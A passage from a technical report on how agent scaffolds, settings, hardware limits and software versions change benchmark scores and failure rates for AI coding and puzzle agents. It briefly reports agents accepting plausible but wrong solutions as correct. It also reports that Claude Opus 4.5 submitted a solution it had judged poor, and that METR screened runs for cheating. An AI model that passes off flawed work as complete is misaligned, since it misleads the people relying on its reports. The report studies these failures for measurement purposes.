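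Adding tools can also help. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface, with and without MCP tools. The tools raised accuracy and reduced the number of steps for most models, though by different amounts. Accuracy sometimes improved even on tasks where none of the tools was useful, perhaps because the list helped the model rule out wrong approaches. These tools gave the agent a second way to act, whereas the extra tools in the ToolBench test could only distract it. *OSWorld-MCP* also measured whether the agent finished the task, which it can do without choosing one designated tool. Studies of the number of tools can therefore reach opposite results and both be right, so a risk model would need to account for how similar the tools are, which model uses them and what counts as a failure.

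### Selection accuracy and task success

Two configurations with the same failure rate can carry very different risks, because the rate doesn't show which of the five errors the agent makes. An agent that calls no tool leaves the user without a result, but an agent that calls the wrong cloud operation may change or delete something. In another test by Li and colleagues, the share of requests on which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19% as the list of tools grew. Wrong choices and malformed calls also became more common.

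Selection accuracy also describes a single choice, while a task may require many. One of Alibaba's networking tasks takes about ten rounds of tool selection. If every choice had to be right and each were independent, an accuracy of 92.4% would give a 45% chance of completing the task, and an accuracy of 78.2% would give 9%. Real agents can notice a wrong call and try again, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show that the ratio of failure rates depends on whether failures are counted per choice or per task. The ratio is 2.9 for a single choice but about 1.7 for the ten-step task, because the task would already fail 55% of the time with the short list.

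An agent may also need tools that the request doesn't mention. On Alibaba Cloud, for example, a user typically has to set up a private network and a virtual switch before creating a load balancer, which spreads traffic over several servers. A search for "load balancer" can find the obvious tool and miss the other two. In the catalogue of 3,616 tools, the first search returned every prerequisite tool for only 24.5% of requests. Letting the model search again raised this to 56.1%, and a map of dependencies prepared in advance raised it to 100%. A test that checks only for the obvious tool would count many of the incomplete results as successes.

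Repantis and colleagues recommend checking separately whether the agent saw the right tool, whether it chose that tool and whether the call succeeded. The agent that misread the sales figures would pass all three checks, so the final answer needs a separate check. Li and colleagues measured the first two, while Hasan and colleagues measured only task completion. Neither study shows how many more tasks would fail if selection accuracy fell by 14 points.

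## SWE-Bench Pro V2: the same coding models in three scaffolds

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) changed the whole scaffold, rather than just a tool description, and counted completed tasks. In this crossed trial, every model worked in every scaffold on the same tasks. The models were GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

SWE-Bench Pro V2 uses the same kind of tasks as SWE-bench. Many tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro were faulty. Some tests checked for behavior that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution could fail in any scaffold. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the tasks. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642.

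The mini-swe-agent scaffold provides a plain shell and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and don't have that limit. Each attempt could last up to 50 minutes.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
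| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

GLM-5.3's differences between scaffolds are all small enough to be chance. Kimi K3 solved 11 more tasks in OpenCode than in Pi (p = 0.03), but this is weak evidence because it was the only significant result in six comparisons for the two stronger models. The evidence is much stronger for Inkling, which solved 66 tasks in OpenCode that it failed in Pi, and only 18 in Pi that it failed in OpenCode. Dan and colleagues don't explain this difference. Separate file tools can't fully explain it, because both Pi and OpenCode have them, and Inkling also did better with the plain shell than in Pi.

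The results count one attempt per task. If an attempt ran out of time or crashed without passing, the researchers ran it again and counted the second attempt. The rerun protects against faults in the test machines, but it gives a slow scaffold another chance, so the trial may understate the effect of speed.

### What a 0.3% share means

Dan and colleagues also split the variance in individual results, where each attempt counts as solved or failed. The task accounts for 31.7% of it, the model for 2.65%, the scaffold for 0.29% and the interaction between model and scaffold for 0.36%. They attribute the remaining 65.0% to variation between runs on a task, but with only one attempt per combination of task, model and scaffold, they can't separate luck from real differences in which tasks suit a particular model and scaffold.

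The share of variance explained by the scaffold can be small even when its effect is large. If one scaffold solved 40% of tasks and another solved 60%, the choice of scaffold would explain only 4% of the variance in individual results. In this trial, the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance, with average scores ranging from 92.2% in Pi to 95.2% in OpenCode.

The shares are very different when calculated from the nine scores in the table, which average out the differences between tasks. Models then account for about 80% of the variance, scaffolds for 9% and the interaction for 11%. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a similar trial on medical tasks, also uses averaged scores but counts the interaction as part of the scaffold's share, which would make that share about 20% here. The same data can therefore give 0.3%, 9% or 20%, so anyone using such a figure in a risk model needs to know how it was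 calculated.

The models' 80% share also depends mostly on Inkling. Without it, the share falls to about a third, although the remaining differences are so small that chance could explain most of them.

### Little room for improvement, and failures the scaffolds caused

Kimi K3 failed only 15 of the 642 tasks in OpenCode, so another scaffold could have raised its score by at most 2.3 points. Scaffolds could make a larger difference on the benchmark's set of 51 hard tasks. There, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffolds was about 2 points for GLM-5.3, 8 for Kimi K3 and 22 for Inkling, which solved 21 of the tasks in Pi and 32 in OpenCode. These figures are rough because each task is worth 2 points and the researchers picked the tasks partly because models had failed them. Still, they suggest that the high overall scores hide part of the scaffold effect. Kimi K3's failures on the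 full set also suggest this, since they rose from 15 in OpenCode to 26 in Pi.

The scaffolds themselves caused some failures. Node runs JavaScript outside a browser, and the copy that Pi and OpenCode gave agents was different from the one used in grading. In 13 attempts, an agent rebuilt a compiled component with the scaffold's copy, and the grader then crashed on that component. Eleven of these attempts were among the 86 failures (about one in eight) of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in those two scaffolds. If these attempts would otherwise have passed, the gap between OpenCode and Pi for Kimi K3 would shrink from 11 tasks to 8.

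Pi and OpenCode initially failed to install in some of the older test environments. The researchers fixed this before the trial. Without the fix, all of those tasks might have been counted as agent failures.

### Larger effects on Terminal-Bench 2.0

*How good is your harness?* reaches a very different conclusion, that choosing the best scaffold raised agents' scores about as much as choosing the best model. It uses a statistical method to attribute differences between scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the set of command-line tasks, to the agents' models and scaffolds. Some scaffolds also worked better with some models than with others.

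Competition may be part of the reason, since *Meta-Harness* (2026) notes that several teams optimize their agents directly for this benchmark. The paper also describes an automatic method that rewrites a scaffold in response to its results. With Claude Opus 4.6, the resulting scaffold scored 76.4%, against 74.7% for one that engineers had tuned by hand. Dan and colleagues used general-purpose scaffolds. A comparison that includes tuned scaffolds should show larger differences, but the gains from tuning may not carry over to other work.

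Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard is also not a crossed trial, so a scaffold can look good because a skilled team entered it with a well-chosen model and settings. Chance is less of a problem, since Guo and colleagues report that official entries include five attempts per task and that many gaps between scaffolds are much larger than the standard errors.

Time limits explain some of the largest gaps between scaffolds. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving OpenAI models from Codex to another scaffold, Terminus-2, lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark. When the agents were given more time, a 20-point gap for GPT-5.4 closed and a 30-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5. More than half of all failed attempts had run out of time. A slow scaffold can therefore fail tasks on this benchmark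 that it would complete in a job without a deadline.

In most wider comparisons, the model mattered more than the scaffold. Buchanan and colleagues point out that the original Terminal-Bench paper found this too, on average. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which combines results from many benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffold. But that calculation assumes each scaffold has the same effect on every model, so it can't show a case like Inkling in Pi. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of research tasks, three scaffolds differed by 2.5 points and the models by 15.

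### Seven scaffolds instead of three

Two larger crossed trials found wider gaps between the best and worst scaffolds than Dan and colleagues did. Both trials compared seven scaffolds, and the gap tends to grow with the number of scaffolds compared.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 274 everyday work tasks, such as cleaning up sales data, and gave partial credit for unfinished work. For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points.

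Much of Qwen's problem in Goose came from trying to use a tool for reading text files, which Goose leaves to the shell. In the 261 Goose runs that the researchers inspected, Qwen called unavailable tools 69 times, nearly always to read a file. Other models switched to the shell, but Qwen often failed to recover. OpenCode has the tool that Qwen expected, and Qwen made no calls to unavailable tools there. An estimate of Goose's effect based on Qwen alone would be badly wrong for the other models.

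Nanobot, the weakest scaffold, also has a large influence on the averages. Without the two lowest-scoring models, Qwen and Gemma-4-31B, average scores differ by at most 4.9 points between models and 4.3 points between scaffolds. This supports the claim in *How good is your harness?* that the choice of model and the choice of scaffold matter about equally. But without Nanobot, the other six scaffolds differ by at most 1.5 points, so avoiding a bad scaffold seems to matter more than finding the best one.

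Yao and colleagues found that models with higher scores varied less between scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.76). This pattern did not extend to the share of tasks on which a model earned full credit. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, but its full-credit share still varied by 9.1 points between scaffolds. GLM-5.3's varied by 13.5 points.

Each combination ran only once, so luck could account for some of this. As a check, the best scaffold for each model was chosen on one group of tasks and then tested on the rest. Compared with one shared scaffold for all models, the per-model choices raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 points and left the average score almost unchanged. Matching scaffolds to models therefore had a real benefit, but a much smaller one than the raw gaps suggest.

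Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, ran three models on 350 coding tasks and repeated every combination three times. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 10.2 points for GLM 5.1 and for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and 24.3 points for Qwen 3.6-flash. The scaffold Hermes Agent came first and GenericAgent came last with all three models. This is the best evidence in these trials for a scaffold effect that holds across models.

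The size of the gaps still depends partly on which scaffolds are included. Without GenericAgent and a tuned version of it, the gaps fall to 4.4, 5.6 and 10.3 points. The automatic method in *Meta-Harness* produced the tuned version, which scored 2.8 to 6.6 points higher than the original. Zheng and colleagues warn that this comparison is not fair, because the method tuned the scaffold on the same tasks used for the final score. The gain still gives a rough idea of how much tuning for a benchmark can add.

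*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also compared four scaffolds under the same tool permissions and resource limits, and their ranking still changed with the model and the benchmark.

The way researchers connect a scaffold to a benchmark can matter more than the scaffold. In a separate test by Zheng and colleagues, GLM 5.1 solved 19.3% of the tasks in the OpenClaw scaffold with a minimal connection and 71.2% with a full one. With the minimal connection, the model had to write out its changes in a strict text format, and the grader could not apply 69.1% of the results. With the full connection, the model edited the files and the benchmark's software extracted the changes. The main comparison used the full connection for every scaffold. Without this precaution, researchers could easily mistake a formatting problem for a bad scaffold.

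### Comparing a change of scaffold with a rerun

Scores can differ little between scaffolds even when they are well below the maximum. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates were 38% to 50% and differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. The trial was too small to rule out a larger effect, since the 95% interval for the 8-point difference runs from 0 to 18 points.

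Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured chance more directly by rerunning the same configurations, using seven models in Claude Code, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a rerun changed the result of 13% of tasks at the median. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. This suggests that much of the unexplained 65% in the trial by Dan and colleagues is due to chance.

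Even a statistically significant gap between scaffolds may not appear in every run. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a larger set of 445 tasks, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-swe-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a gap that would have looked like a real effect if that had been the only run. Liu and Han estimate that one run per scaffold on 445 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points.

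Some differences between scaffolds were too large to be due to chance. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on the larger set. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single response. When a response hits the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. Thirty-four OpenCode attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. When the researchers raised the limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, although that increase could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

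With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-swe-agent by 14 points over two runs on the hard tasks, but the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. Even within one benchmark, then, which scaffold does better can depend on the model, and the gap can nearly disappear on other tasks.

### Token costs and kinds of failure

Scaffolds often change the number of tokens a task takes more than the chance of success. In the trial by Dan and colleagues, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, although it solved ten fewer tasks in Pi. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million per solved task in every scaffold.

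Liu and Han also found that the scaffold's effect on cost depends on the model. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in success. For Claude Opus 5.5, it cost less than 10% more. The cost depends on how much fixed text the scaffold sends at each step, how much history it keeps and how many steps the model takes. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-swe-agent sends 800. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still used the most tokens in mini-swe-agent. It took 141 steps there, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and each step made the history longer.

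Vats and Golev report a much larger effect, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. This figure is doubtful because their numbers imply that Goose used only about 700 tokens per turn with one of the models, too few if the scaffold resends its instructions and full history each time. Goose reports a single total, which may leave out most of the repeated text. Harness-Bench measured both scaffolds on its own tasks and found about 249,000 tokens per task for Goose and 331,000 for OpenCode, a ratio of 1.3.

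The types of failure are more useful for estimating risk than the failure rate alone. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 25 of the 50 tasks in both OpenCode and OpenHands, but it failed in different ways. In OpenHands, six of its failures were plausible but wrong solutions that the agent accepted as correct, while OpenCode had none of these. MiniMax M2.5 had eight such failures in OpenHands and none in OpenCode, where it more often ran out of time, a failure that a user would notice at once. The counts are small and come from a sorting rule applied after the runs, but accepted wrong solutions are the failures most likely to reach a working system unnoticed.

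## ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Code: configurations set by the developer

A developer can also change an agent's results by altering a few settings in one scaffold. A clear example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation made to test how well AI systems learn. The games have no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for OpenAI's flagship model, published on the same day in September 2026: 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

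The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but it has to choose what to record. The Provider Adapter adds two features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and it compacts the history when it gets long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Gap in points |
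|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model thinks before it acts, makes a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the adapter, where scores have little room to rise. The adapter was also 34% to 60% cheaper at every effort level. The 61.5-point gap in the bottom row is puzzling, because with effort set to none there should be little private reasoning to preserve. Either the setting doesn't switch reasoning off completely or much of the gain comes from how the adapter handles the rest of the history.

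### Why one minus the score is not a failure rate

It is tempting to read 62.7% as a failure rate of 37.3%. But the score also depends on how many moves the agent needs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for each completed level:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human baseline actions}}{\text{agent's actions}}\right)^2$$

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level on their first encounter with the game. An agent that needs twice as many actions scores 25% on the level. An agent that needs fewer can score up to 115%, which can make up for a slow level in the same game. Each game's score is an average of its level scores that gives later levels more weight, and the final score is the average over all games.

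Astra's score in the Standard harness doesn't show how often it failed. An agent that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63% without failing anything. An agent that matched the baseline but never finished the last level of any five-level game would score 66.7%, despite failing one level in five and leaving every game unfinished. The adapter score is easier to interpret, because each unfinished level limits the game's score, so 99.9% means that Astra finished nearly everything. The two scores fall short of 100% by 37.3 and 0.1 percentage points, but the ratio between those gaps, 373, doesn't measure how much the failure rate changed.

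The scoring rule has also changed. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline was previously the second-best human player and the cap was 100%. The new rule raised scores by about half a point.

### OpenAI's reading and ARC Prize's

OpenAI had criticized the official harness before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Bigio and Sanders, 2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction enabled, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and used a sixth of the output tokens.

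OpenAI trains its models with both features and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex, so it considers the higher score more representative of real use. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the adapter to measure what a model can do with its maker's own features. It now publishes both scores, though it still expects a future artificial general intelligence to manage with the plain interface.

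OpenAI's argument is stronger for estimating a product's failure rate, because a test should use the settings that customers use. But not every customer uses OpenAI's settings. OpenAI recommends its newer programming interface over an older one, and reports that outside testers have dropped reasoning messages in the past. Companies that build their own agents could make the same mistake.

The two kinds of score are also easy to mix up. The results table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and mentions Astra's harness only in a footnote. As The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness.

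### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

A company's own scaffold doesn't always give its model an advantage. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR normally uses its own two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop of actions and results. At each step, Triframe has extra copies of the model give advice, propose several actions and rate them, and then it carries out the best one. Critics suspected that tests with these scaffolds underestimate what models can do in products that companies have tuned for them.

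METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared ReAct with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Claude Opus 4.5, and Triframe with Codex using GPT-5. Each model had the same token budget in both scaffolds. METR also checked the runs for cheating and rescored correct answers that the grader had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks.

To account for chance, METR used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the results and recalculates the time horizon. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, but the difference is not statistically significant. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed its result.

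The test can't rule out a moderate difference, and METR thinks small changes to the prompts might help both products. Preliminary results also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 does the reverse, which would mean each product was compared with the better of METR's two scaffolds for its model. Still, the result is very different from the one on ARC-AGI-3. METR describes differences in prompts, planning and helper agents, not in whether the model keeps its earlier reasoning. Removing something the model relies on, such as that reasoning, may therefore affect results more than adding features does.

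Some of the errors reflected the products' design. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help, although no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan to the end, identified its solution as poor, and submitted it anyway. A person using either product can normally reply or object.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

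| Change | In effect | Models affected | Reported effect | How Anthropic found the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Slightly worse results and much shorter waits in internal tests | User complaints |
| Bug that cleared old reasoning on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices, with no score given | User reports, then more than a week of investigation |
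| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus models | Tests that removed lines of the prompt one at a time |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, because at high effort Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. It announced the new default inside the product and let users switch back, but most kept the new setting.

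The second change was meant to save money and time. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once. Instead, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. The model could continue working but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. ARC Prize's Standard harness removes reasoning in much the same way by design. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce.

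The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic had seen no decline in weeks of internal testing. It found the 3% drop only when it investigated the complaints with a broader set of evaluations. If the drop is 3 percentage points and the model previously passed 80% of the time, its failure rate rises from 20% to 23%, a ratio of 1.15.

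A drop of that size is easy to miss. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that a score based on one run per task can vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run is used. The complaints were also hard to interpret because the changes affected different users at different times. Between March 4 and April 20, someone using Opus 4.6 in Claude Code could have gone through five states: lower effort, lower effort with the bug, the bug alone, none of the three changes, and the instruction to write less.

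Anthropic's programming interface, through which other companies use the same models, was not affected. Anyone who tested Opus 4.6 through the interface in early April would have found nothing wrong, while Claude Code users were having trouble. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version, to test every change to the system prompt on each model, and to release risky changes gradually.

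### Memory and processor limits

Even with the same model and scaffold, the computer that runs the agent's commands can affect the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a test of a Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. The six resource settings ranged from strictly enforcing those amounts to imposing no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement (p < 0.01).

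The gain came from fewer infrastructure errors and from letting the agent use methods that need a lot of memory. Under strict limits, the system shut down a task's environment if it used too much memory even briefly. Such infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut them to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed, because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by only another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4 points because the agent could now use memory-intensive methods. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing several large software packages, which exhausts a small memory allowance before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory.

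The effect was in the same direction for other Claude models, though its size varied. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, giving the agent five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, probably because those tasks need less memory. Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their resources. The same caution applies to a failure rate measured on a powerful test machine if the agent will later run on a smaller one.

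### Failure rates that go out of date

Coding scaffolds change often, and many update themselves without asking the user. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 10 to 18 releases a week for four popular ones. Many of these are test builds. Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, had 288 releases in 201 days, of which only about 45 were stable.

To isolate the effect of updates to Qwen Code, researchers ran the same copy of Qwen3-Next-80B in 35 stable releases of the tool, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with two attempts each. The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend over time. Token use per task rose by more than 70% from the early releases to the latest. One update, released a day after the previous version, increased token use by 52% and left the success rate unchanged at 26%. It had passed all the project's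 automated tests, which check whether the code works, not how well the agent performs.

Some of the 16-point range is due to chance. The two attempts at a task gave different results 12.3% of the time, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 points for each release. With that error, the scores of 35 equally good releases would be expected to spread over about 10 points. Some of the differences are therefore probably real, but the study can't reliably show which releases were worse. It may also understate the risk from updates, because the researchers excluded one release in which a bug had severely restricted the agent's tools.

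Ben Sghaier and colleagues recommend that researchers report the scaffold's version as well as the model's. To identify the configuration, a report would also need to include the reasoning effort, the system prompt and the resource limits. At a failure rate near 30%, retesting every release with a margin of error of 3 points takes roughly 900 runs per release, or about 1,400 a week at the pace of Qwen Code's stable releases. Staying on one version requires less testing and prevents unnoticed changes, but it keeps existing faults. A user who had frozen Claude Code at its early April version would probably still have the bug that cleared the model's reasoning.

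## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: whether scaffolds change model rankings

Few organizations can retest every model in every scaffold, so most rely on published rankings. A ranking produced with one scaffold is useful for another only if the models keep roughly the same order.

A team at Princeton University runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. On three benchmarks, the team compared scaffolds built for the benchmark with a generalist scaffold that used the same tools and prompts throughout. The specialized scaffold did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on one coding benchmark and 9 of 12 on a science benchmark, but the generalist was cheaper in 20 of those 24. The total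 has since reached 26,597 runs, according to the HAL site, and the team has paused adding new models.

Some failures came from the setup around the model. On three benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. One benchmark told agents to return a blank answer if they couldn't find the information, but the scaffold told them to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". Some models put their reason for not answering in the answer field, which lowered their scores.

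### The 48-point gap

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a gap of nearly 48 points between SWE-agent and the generalist scaffold when both use o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. The leaderboard's results confirm this gap on *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a random sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | SWE-agent | Generalist | Gap in points | Failure-rate ratio |
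|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low effort | 54% | 6% | 48 | 2.0 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 50% | 2% | 48 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 46% | 12% | 34 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | 34 | 2.1 |

Each score comes from one run, but a difference of 24 tasks out of 50 is far too large to be due to chance, and it appeared at both effort levels. Smaller gaps in this table are less certain, because two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 in the same scaffold differed by 14 points.

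The table doesn't show why o4-mini did so badly in the generalist scaffold. A specific incompatibility between the model and the scaffold is plausible, since o3, another OpenAI model, also scored 46% in one scaffold and zero in the other. A minimal connection to the benchmark had a similar effect on GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that among comparable frontier models on long tasks, the scaffold often affects scores more than the model does. Their three examples fit this claim. At the settings they cite, the scores of o4-mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 span 22 points in SWE-agent and 28 in the generalist scaffold, and each model loses more than 28 points when its scaffold changes. Across the full leaderboard, however, SWE-agent scores range from 6% or less for DeepSeek R1 to 72% for Sonnet 4.5 at high effort, a gap of at least 66 points. The claim is easier to satisfy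 because it covers only models of similar strength, which by definition differ little.

### Models that change places

A large scaffold effect doesn't have to change the ranking. If every model lost 30 points, the order would stay the same. The order did change on CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent has to install and run the code behind a published scientific paper and answer questions about the results. The leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page gives these scores on its 45 tasks:

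| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.9% | 46.7% |

Opus 4.1 ranked first of these four models in CORE-Agent, the scaffold built for the benchmark, and last in Claude Code. The other three kept their order and scored 18 to 36 points higher in Claude Code. Opus 4.1 led Opus 4.5 by only four tasks in CORE-Agent, which could be chance, but it trailed by 16 tasks in Claude Code, a gap too large to be chance.

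The HAL team had already published a score of 42.2% for Opus 4.5 when Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher, sent them the Claude Code results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the team spent three days checking these results before declaring the benchmark solved. Manual grading raised the Claude Code score to 95.5%. The gap between the two scores therefore reflects both the change of scaffold and corrections to the grading, so 35.6 points is the better estimate of the scaffold's effect.

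The reversal is even clearer on GAIA, a set of questions that require web search and reasoning. The leaderboard's pages for *GAIA Benchmark* and *HF Open Deep Research*, a research scaffold, together show that Claude Opus 4 beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 57.6% to 37.0% in that scaffold. Opus 4 lost by 30.3% to 56.4% in the generalist scaffold. With 165 questions, neither gap is likely to be due to chance. But the two models scored almost the same in the generalist scaffold at high reasoning effort, 64.9% and 64.2%, so the 30.3% run may have been faulty.

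### Separating the model from the scaffold

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, reanalyzed HAL to estimate how far the whole ranking depends on the scaffold, which individual reversals don't show. They used generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing that can estimate how much the student, the questions and the examiner each contribute to an exam score. In the reanalysis, models are the students, tasks are the questions and scaffolds are the examiners. A model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two models.

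The first step is to describe the probability $p$ that a model in a scaffold solves a task:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu + u_T + u_M + u_S + u_{TM} + u_{TS} + u_{MS}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall level. The next three terms represent how easy the task is, how strong the model is in general and how good the scaffold is in general. The last three are interactions. For example, $u_{MS}$ is positive when a model does better in a scaffold than their separate strengths would predict. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so adding a term multiplies the odds by a factor, as in the corrected formula from human reliability analysis.

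The second step is to estimate how widely each term varies. These variances are written $\sigma_T^2$, $\sigma_M^2$ and so on. The third step is to choose what the leaderboard should rank, because that determines which differences count as signal and which as noise. For models alone, the reliability of a ranking based on $n_T$ tasks and $n_S$ scaffolds is

$$R_M = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{TM}^2}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{n_S} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_T n_S}}$$

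The signal, $\sigma_M^2$, is the variance in the models' general strength. The first noise term, $\sigma_{TM}^2/n_T$, is the variance from models suiting some tasks better than others, and it shrinks as tasks are added. The second, $\sigma_{MS}^2/n_S$, is the variance from models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and only adding scaffolds reduces it. The last variance, $\sigma_e^2$, covers luck and anything specific to one combination of task, model and scaffold. Few combinations ran more than once, so the method can't separate the two and fixes their total at $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29.

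The variances $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_S^2$ are absent because a hard task or a poor scaffold lowers every model's score equally if all the models face it. A reliability of 1 would mean that the measured ranking reflects only lasting differences between models, and a reliability of 0 would mean that it reflects none of them.

### Why more tasks can't replace more scaffolds

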